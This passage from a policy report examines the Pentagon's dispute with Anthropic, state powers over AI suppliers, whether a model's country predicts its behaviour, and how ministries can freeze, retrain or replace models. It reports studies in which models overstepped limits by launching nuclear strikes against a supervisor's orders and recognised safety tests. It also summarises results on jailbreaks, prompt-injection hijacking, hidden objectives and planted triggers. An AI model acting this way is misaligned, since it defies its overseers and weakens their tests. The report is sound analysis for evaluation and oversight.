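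Her reading better fits the statute's title and first few verbs, but the majority's better fits "any person". The drafters wrote one definition for every kind of information technology, years before anyone sold a model that could decline a request, so neither side can be sure what they would have wanted. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and finds support for a narrower reading in what members of Congress wrote and said at the time.

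The answer also matters to contractors outside AI. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. A satellite company that limits where its terminals work, or an engine maker that insists on doing its own repairs, also controls how its product functions. Under the majority's reading, a secretary might be able to designate either one a supply chain risk after a disagreement over terms.

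Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts part of this concern. He agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, although he thinks she decided the case wrongly. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main rivals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former military service secretaries and retired senior officers.

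On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as open in mid-November.

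By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court sometimes steps in. Until it acts, the section 4713 designation stands and keeps Anthropic's models off defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. The D.C. Circuit refused that month to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interfering with the military's purchases during a conflict.

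### What other American suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. The contract language it published ties the limits on surveillance and weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon could say that it had conceded nothing beyond the law.

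Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards under this arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked to the press and that the government later cited in court. That seems too harsh if OpenAI does run its own safeguards in the cloud, as it says, because they could then block a forbidden request. Anthropic's policy had firmer wording on the two uses, but Anthropic had no way to see or stop a violation.

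The Pentagon's choice is odd if its main fear was interference. It excluded Anthropic, which had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and signed with OpenAI, which says it continues to run controls on its deployed models. OpenAI could in principle tighten a filter during an operation, which is close to what Michael accused Anthropic of being able to do. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or it cared less about technical access than about who had the legal right to decide.

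The Pentagon's later agreements with eight companies for classified networks suggest that most of the industry has accepted its position. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into AI contracts by early July, so the newer agreements presumably contain it. But the full contracts are not public, and companies may have negotiated undisclosed technical safeguards or side assurances. A supplier that accepts the term can still train its model to refuse some lawful requests. The documents in which the military asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggest that officials understand this.

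### What a government can order a company to do

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether it would have worked. The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. This suits a case where a factory is selling its steel to someone else, but Anthropic was already supplying Claude, and the dispute was over the conditions of supply.

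This difference matters because the Commerce Department's regulations under the Act allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were such terms, because it had applied them to the military from the start. If the government wanted a version of Claude retrained to refuse less, Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell that product. Government lawyers could have answered that Congress did not intend private conditions to defeat an emergency law. That argument would probably be stronger for lifting a contract term than for ordering new training, because new training is different work.

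Even a lawful order to retrain a model would be hard to enforce. The best engineers might resign, and if the others produced a disappointing model, a court would struggle to tell whether they had sabotaged the work, done it half-heartedly, or failed at something difficult. It is easier for a court to tell whether a factory has delivered 1,000 shells.

France has broader powers on paper. Since a 2023 reform, its defence code has allowed the government, by decree in the Council of Ministers, to requisition any person, company, property or service needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities, the population or the country's territory. The owner is entitled to compensation. As written, this covers Mistral's weights, its computers and the labour of its engineers. The reform also lets officials put military orders ahead of a company's other orders. If Mistral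 closed the brigade's account in a crisis, the French government could therefore order the company to reopen it or could requisition its computers. The code has no provision specifically about how a company must train a model.

Chinese law imposes wider duties with fewer conditions. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered mobilisation. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules do not cover a model built only for the army, but if a developer trains one model for both markets, much of the training done to comply with them would carry over to military use. A Chinese developer is much less likely than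 Anthropic to win a public lawsuit against its defence ministry, so the state probably has more control than the laws alone suggest.

The journalist Ana Maria Constantin writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the dispute could not take this form in Europe. EU law does have a similar provision, though, in the 2009 directive on defence procurement. It lets an authority exclude a bidder that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the authority may rely on secret evidence. A European ministry could use that clause against a supplier it no longer trusted. But the clause covers only companies competing for a particular contract, and it would not support an order like Hegseth's to every company that works with the military.

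### Which control was at stake

The dispute began over what officers were allowed to ask Claude to do. Michael's memorandum then shifted it to shutdown, an argument the government largely dropped once it was clear that Anthropic lacked access. That left control over the behaviour of future models, on which the D.C. Circuit's ruling depends. The update channel mattered only because it would deliver new behaviour, and the Pentagon could already refuse updates.

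Buying the hypothetical command-post assistant from a domestic company would therefore give the ministry much more protection against a sudden withdrawal, but it would do little to prevent an unwanted refusal. The ministry could order the company to keep the service running, but it would still need the company's cooperation or its own engineers to change how the assistant answers questions about targets. The drone's maker could likewise neglect a type of vehicle in the next round of training without breaking any order to deliver.

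| Legal tool | Against a supplier at home | Against a supplier abroad | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to deliver, or requisition | Available in the United States, France and China, on different conditions | Reaches only staff and property inside the buyer's territory | Keeps a service or deliveries going |
| Export ban | Available, as the June 2026 order showed | Not available over the supplier's own exports | Denies the model to others |
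| Exclusion from contracts | Available, but the company may have strong rights in court | Available, often with fewer legal obstacles | Removes the supplier without changing its model |
| Law on how models must behave | Can cover development as well as use | Can usually cover only what the supplier sells or operates in the country | Changes behaviour, if officials can check compliance |
| Prosecution for sabotage | The state can search offices and arrest staff | Needs help from the supplier's government | Deters a deliberate shutdown or corrupted update |

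The Pentagon used exclusion, the power that depends least on where the supplier is. Congress had excluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek a few months earlier without needing authority over its staff or offices. A domestic company may even be harder to exclude. Anthropic won an injunction in California within about three weeks of its designation, partly because it is an American company with constitutional rights. Foreign companies sometimes have legal protection too. Lin cited a recent case in which the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, as a military company, although it left the listing in place.

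Anthropic's competitors eventually accepted the Pentagon's term. The United States has several developers of leading models, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without a supplier. France relies much more heavily on Mistral, whose chief executive promises not to interfere with military use. If he or a later owner withdrew that promise, the French government could seize the weights and the data centre, but it would have no other French company of the same standing to train the next version.

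## Whether a model's origin shows how it will behave

A government that cannot dictate how a company trains its models can still choose which companies to buy from, and most sourcing rules base that choice on country. Choosing by country gives the government some control over model behaviour only if models from the same country behave alike. On the evidence so far, Chinese models are reluctant to discuss certain subjects concerning China, but models from the same country differ widely in how readily they recommend force.

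### What counts as a model's origin

A model's origin could mean the country of the company that sells it, the place of its pretraining or post-training, the source of its training data, or the country of its base model. Suppose a Polish company sells the brigade its assistant. The company took a Chinese open-weight model and had it post-trained in France on examples written by an American model. An official could argue that the product is Polish, Chinese, French or American.

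Such mixtures are common. *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Luong, 2026). In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

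Some Chinese models may also have learned from American ones. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from models such as Claude and GPT to train their own.

South Korea had to define a domestic model in 2026 because public funding depended on the definition. According to Newsspace, the country's national model programme has a budget of 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, and aims for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The government selected five groups, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. They had to build their models from scratch, and the science ministry stressed that fine-tuning a foreign model would not count, as Digital Today reported.

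Disputes began as soon as the groups presented their models at the end of December 2025. The head of another Korean AI company alleged that Upstage had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage responded on 2 January by showing its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) at a public session, according to KoreaTechDesk, and its accuser apologised.

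Naver had a weaker defence. It acknowledged using a Qwen encoder, a component that typically converts images or sound into a form the language model can process. The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that officials gave the encoder's weights as the reason. Naver accepted the decision.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the ministry's test. The technical criteria require a group to train the whole model from scratch with its own architecture, data and training process, but allow open-source tools. The policy and ethical criteria require the group to be transparent and respect open-source licences, and forbid any outside licence that limits the country's control over the model.

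This tests origin much better than a share of component cost does. It would catch a free foreign model, and its licence condition resembles the European design authority rule. But it does not assess what the model refuses or how it ranks options. The first round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user feedback (The Asia Business Daily, 2026), and these scores covered performance, usefulness, cost and impact. An entirely Korean model could pass the independence test and still give a brigade evasive answers about North Korea.

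The test may also be strictest about the wrong things. An image encoder probably has little effect on what a model refuses to write. A group that trained its model on a Chinese model's answers could copy many of that model's behaviours without using any of its weights. The requirement for self-developed data would formally prohibit this, but outsiders can compare two sets of weights more easily than they can trace the source of training text.

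After the first round, officials considered separate standards and points for the from-scratch requirement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). On 18 August the ministry sent Upstage, SK Telecom and LG through to the third round, Money Today (2026) reported. The ministry eliminated Motif, which had joined after the first round, and Motif challenged the result. The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asking whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changes every three to six months.

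### How Chinese models differ from American ones

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute NIST, has evaluated a series of Chinese models. Its latest work is mostly about capability. In September 2026 it found that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe that result in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and add tests by their employer, Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never got past those of the Claude models tested.

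*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July CAISI and its British counterpart scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. CAISI noted that Kimi K3 was still ahead of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 then took the lead among open-weight models, although Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai therefore seems to have made the improvement in about two months without new pretraining.

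CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more informative about behaviour. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have changed the model during the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

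The part of the assessment most relevant to the command-post assistant concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model will read. CAISI combined these three hiding places with four malicious tasks and used the best of 31 public attacks in each case. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

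DeepSeek's models had done far worse in September 2025. NIST reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The two evaluations did not use identical attacks, but a buyer who concluded from DeepSeek's results that all Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

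Some of the gap also comes from how companies deliver their models. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with the filters their developers place around them, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. Comparing GLM-5.2 with American open-weight models would have been a fairer test of the effect of origin.

The evidence that origin matters is strongest for politics. CAISI has measured how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, matched about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a smaller gap for DeepSeek V3.1, with 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English. An army that tested its assistant only in English could miss most of this behaviour,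 which might appear when intelligence staff gave it intercepted Chinese messages.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports an experiment in which requests stayed the same except for the country they concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than in a foreign or fictional country. Requests that could help people organise drew more refusals, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The gap in refusal rates between China and other countries also appeared in open-weight models, so a ministry does not necessarily avoid it by running its own copy.

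However, some Chinese restrictions are applied outside the model's weights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, such as the claim that Taiwan is independent in practice. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political topics. For some of the rest, the company running the service appeared to be blocking the answer. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about China-critical claims (83 per cent) than with requests about harmless ones (70 per cent).

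Training a model to follow political rules may also affect its other work, which should concern an army more than whether the model will discuss the Tiananmen protests. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when given neutral prompts. The figure was 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the programming. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese political rules.

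That result is for one model, released in January 2025, and may not hold for newer ones. But worse code is more worrying than a refusal, because the user would have no reason to suspect it. A Taiwanese officer who asked for a program to protect a base might get worse code than a Brazilian officer who made the same request.

### What survives when others retrain the weights

The House Homeland Security Committee says adapted models retain the original's training and behaviour. How much they retain depends on what the new developer does. The committee also reports that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Developers can remove political refusals in a similar way. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original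 avoided.

Three companies trained a smaller version of R1 1776 in turn. Meta pretrained the base model, Llama, in the United States, DeepSeek trained it further on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Perplexity retrained the result to remove the censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested the DeepSeek and Perplexity versions and found signs of Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's, despite its American base. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a separate finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passes to models trained on its answers.

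The researchers' attempts to find censored topics in Perplexity's version failed until they compressed it by storing its weights less precisely. Refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions then reappeared. Compression is a routine way to fit a large model onto smaller servers, such as those a brigade could take into the field. If a ministry's engineers tested the full model and then compressed it, they would not know whether the censorship had returned.

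In this example, the model's political behaviour came from post-training, and its pretraining in America did not prevent that. Perplexity could remove the refusals only because it knew which topics to look for, and it would have been much less likely to notice a model writing weaker code for Tibet. A product sold under another name could carry a hidden flaw of that kind past the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek.

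### How models from one country differ among themselves

For a commander, a model's willingness to recommend force matters more than its views on Chinese history. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, is the largest recent comparison. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences to raise the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced 380,560 responses.

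In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its responses, and another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM, did so most often, in 23 per cent. The table shows how consistent each model was when the researchers repeated the same escalation prompt.

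| Model | Developer's country | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | United States | 72% | 13% |
| Claude | United States | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Llama | United States | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE | China | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen | China | 37% | 27% |
| GLM | China | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | China | 25% | 42% |

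The four Chinese models mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 30 per cent of prompts on average, and the four American models on 18 per cent. There may be a real national difference, but four models from each country are too few to establish one, and ERNIE did as well as Claude. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences between models to where their developers are based.

The American models did not share a pattern either. Gemini was the most likely of all eight to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 per cent. Claude never recommended using them, while Llama chose conventional force most often. A model's record on escalation was also a poor predictor of its other advice. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, although GLM was far more likely to make nuclear threats.

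How often the models chose nuclear options depended heavily on the country they were advising. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea. Tests in which a model advised Washington would therefore be a poor guide to the advice a French ministry would get. Some of these differences may reflect real national doctrines, and the study cannot show which answers were right because it has no human answers for comparison. It also used only English prompts with fixed options.

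In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three American models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed each step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
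|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it only because random accidents in the game made its chosen action more extreme. GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed the most when games had a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out war, its typical highest level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. None of the three models ever made a concession, even when losing badly.

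Claude looks restrained in the first study and aggressive in the second. The studies used different versions, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, but the set-up probably matters too. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Payne's models could be losing after many turns. A ministry would have got a very different idea of the same company's models depending on which study it relied on.

A study published in 2024 also found escalation, in models that are now obsolete. Researchers had five American models play eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably. *Managing Escalation* repeated the game with two simple changes that any user could make, and escalation fell substantially. Some of the behaviour that a ministry might blame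 on a model's maker therefore depends on how the ministry's own staff set the model up.

A 2025 study found that 12 newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and several American ones, took catastrophic actions in simulations without being told to, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says these actions included nuclear strikes that the models launched against a supervisor's orders.

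### Whether a buyer can find out by testing

If origin is a poor guide to how a model handles a crisis, the ministry will have to test each model. Running each prompt once is not enough, because in Jensen and colleagues' study all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Finding rare faults takes many more tests. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 requests, the ministry has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 500 requests (0.999 to the power of 500). It would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

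That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A behaviour planted in training can make the first assumption false. If it appears only under a condition that testers do not think to create, like the date in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, millions of ordinary requests may not reveal it. The House committees list hidden differences in behaviour as a risk of Chinese models. A dishonest employee or tampered training data could also introduce them into a French or American model, although a buyer may reasonably think them more likely in a model from a hostile state.

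Models that recognise tests weaken the second assumption. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in a real operation, although the finding does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The same doubt applies to the tests that the Pentagon runs before it deploys a new Claude model.

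Buying from another country would not avoid the problem of models recognising safety tests. Chinese models had almost no awareness of being tested until early 2026 but had nearly caught up with American ones by June, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that the company Neo Research found could recognise them.

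Interpretability researchers also try to look inside a model. Anthropic has one of the leading teams, and the company already monitors its own systems with the help of the team's tools, which translate a model's internal activity into text. Yet Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nobody currently has a method to verify that an advanced model will not cause catastrophic escalation in military use.

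The drone is easier to test because its recognition software has a narrow task. Testers can count how many vehicles it finds in images with known contents. A buyer can probably learn more from the source of its training images than from the nationality of its maker. If a French company trained it mostly on photographs of clean vehicles in summer, it may perform badly in a Finnish winter. Tests could still miss a planted trigger, but they would give the ministry a clear measure of ordinary failures.

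### What access to the developer adds

Supporters of domestic production can reply that outside testing is a poor substitute for access to the developer. A ministry that can read the training data, inspect the records and question the staff knows much more than one that receives only the finished weights. In the Korean dispute, Upstage used its logs and checkpoints to answer an accusation within days. The accusation was based on studying its finished model from outside.

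Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. A ministry using an open-weight model would be somewhere in between, because it would have the weights but usually not the training data.

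However, the successful teams knew there was something to find, and a ministry usually would not. Even an inspector who reads every training example may miss a problem. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from training data that has no visible connection to those preferences, if the two models share a base model.

Anthropic has all the access to its own models that a ministry could demand from a domestic supplier, including the data, records and engineers. It still says that its best tools for looking inside a model are not reliable enough to depend on. With that access, a ministry can establish who trained a model, what they tried to teach it and which examples they used. If the model fails, investigators can compare training checkpoints to find when the fault first appeared, which they could seldom do with a closed foreign model.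 But the ministry cannot yet use the records to predict what the model will recommend in a new kind of crisis.

Access to training records also depends on more than where the supplier is based. A domestic supplier may keep its records closed unless the contract or the law requires it to open them, and a foreign supplier could agree to give a buyer access. A domestic company that built its model from Alibaba's Qwen can show the ministry only the records of its own part of the training, because Alibaba has the rest.

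## What a state needs in order to freeze, change or replace a model

A ministry cannot reliably predict what a model will recommend in a new crisis from the model's origin or training records. It therefore needs ways to respond if the model behaves unexpectedly after delivery. The options are to keep using a version it knows, correct the model, or switch to another one, and a ministry may be able to do only one of these.

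### Freezing a version

To freeze a model, a ministry needs its own copy of the weights, a licence that does not lapse, and machines that can run the model without the supplier's help. It also needs copies of the filters and instructions, because changing either can alter the assistant's answers even if the weights stay the same. It should also keep the software that runs the model, because the same weights can give slightly different answers on other software.

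Most defence ministries could obtain the hardware. Suppose the command-post assistant has a trillion weights, like Mistral's Large 4. At one byte each, the weights need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, would hold them and leave 128 gigabytes for the officers' questions and documents.

The brigade would also need spares. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips, during which faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times. At that rate, a server with eight chips would have almost a 40 per cent chance of at least one such fault in a year. The brigade's fault rate could be lower, because answering questions may strain the chips less than training does, but dust in a field headquarters could raise it.

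If the assistant runs in the supplier's cloud, the ministry cannot freeze it and can only get the supplier to promise to keep the old version available.

A frozen assistant can still read this morning's reports, because it looks them up instead of relying on its training. But its reasoning will not improve, and if an enemy finds a hidden instruction that hijacks it, that instruction will keep working until someone adds a filter or retrains the model. Freezing is worse for the drone, because it cannot look up a new vehicle in a document.

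### Changing behaviour

Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss enemy positions near a hospital, but the commander wants it to describe them and alert the legal adviser. The staff should try the easiest changes first, rewriting the instructions and then switching off the filters in a test copy. If the assistant still refuses, the cause is probably in the weights. The ministry then needs the right to retrain the model, examples of the answers it wants, computing power, engineers, and test sets to check whether retraining made anything else worse.

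Engineers seldom have to adjust every weight. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. An adapter represents a change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together these contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is a separate file, so the ministry can remove it if the assistant gets worse.

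The training examples are harder to obtain. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts to remove political refusals from DeepSeek-R1. Removing a single military refusal might take far fewer, but officers and lawyers with other work to do would have to write or check the answers.

An adapter fits only the model it was trained with, so the ministry has to train a new one when it changes models, but it can reuse its examples and test questions with any model. A ministry with limited bargaining power should therefore insist on owning the examples and test questions, even if that means giving up its claim to the retrained weights.

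Cooke's paper for CSIS recommends that contracts name the person who decides when to retrain a model and the events that prompt a decision, such as falling accuracy, incident reports from users, or a change in the conditions of use. The paper also proposes a faster approval route for routine updates because, as the European Defence Agency noted in 2025, military AI needs updates too often for each one to go through the full approval process. Retraining the drone on new pictures of vehicles in familiar terrain could take the faster route, though it would still need a test on the older vehicles. Using the drone to look for people would require a full review.

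### Replacing the assistant's model, step by step

Suppose the assistant's supplier gives the ministry 90 days' notice that it will end the service. The ministry first has to find every program that sends requests to the model. Besides the assistant, these may include a translation tool and a contractor's logistics software that nobody in the brigade knew relied on the model.

The ministry then needs a second model with security approval for classified work. Getting that approval could take the whole notice period, since testing ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified portal took months. A ministry that approved a reserve model in advance can skip this step.

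The third step is to connect the new model. If the ministry's software uses a standard format for requests and answers, as Wei and Shu recommend, programmers may be able to do this by changing only an address. They still have to adjust instructions written for the old model, because the new one may respond to them differently. If the new supplier also changes the component that searches the brigade's files, staff must rebuild the index, because the existing one stores each document as a list of numbers that only the old component can use.

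Next, the staff give both models the same 1,000 saved questions with known answers. Suppose the old model gets 900 right and the new one 875. That drop of 25 could come from 105 changed results, with the new model right on 40 questions the old one got wrong and wrong on 65 the old one got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The staff should read those 65 questions, because the new model is not ready if most of them concern minefields, while errors that mostly concern spelling may not matter.

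The two models then run in parallel for a few weeks. Officers keep using the old model's answers, while the new model receives the same requests and only the evaluators see its answers. This reveals problems that tests with saved questions miss, such as slow answers when everyone uses the assistant at once. It requires enough hardware to run both models, and the old supplier's service must still work.

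Finally, the ministry switches one headquarters at a time to the new model and trains its officers. They know when to distrust the old model, but will have to learn this again for the new one. The ministry should also keep the old version ready to restore, if the licence allows.

Replacing the drone's model takes fewer steps in software but more in the field. Engineers have to adapt the new model to the drone's chip, check that it runs fast enough, and test it in flight. Soldiers then have to load it onto every drone, including those already at the front.

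### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The best evidence of how long a replacement takes comes from the Pentagon, which began removing Claude in early 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's announcement that Anthropic would continue its services for "no more than six months" during the transition. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Scientific American reported, but installing a replacement took longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran.

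| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The Pentagon orders removal within 180 days |
| 17 March | Stanley says the transition will take more than a month to start |
| June | Michael says about two-thirds is complete |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent is complete |
| 29–30 September | Final deadline |

The 180 days from the March order would have ended on 1 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory held its contractors to that date, according to a memo that Breaking Defense obtained. For the Pentagon as a whole, MeriTalk gives the deadline as 29 September, and Outlook Business reports that a government lawyer told the court the work would finish by 30 September.

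On 10 September, 189 days after the order, about a tenth of the work remained, so the Pentagon had missed the original 180-day deadline. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that later deadline. It does not appear to have announced that it did, and on 14 October Constantin still gave the September figure as the latest. Michael did not explain what the percentages measured. If they counted systems, the last tenth could have included the hardest ones.

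It is also unclear what the military lost in the transition. Michael said it had "been great", and that users of the Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had pushed for the transition and was in charge of it, so his account needs independent confirmation. The Pentagon does not appear to have published test results or the cost of the change.

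Two reported losses are hard to attribute to the replacement. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or connect to an email inbox, and those limits would have held back any model. Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects this loss to the dispute, but it came during the June export order, which had already cut off most users.

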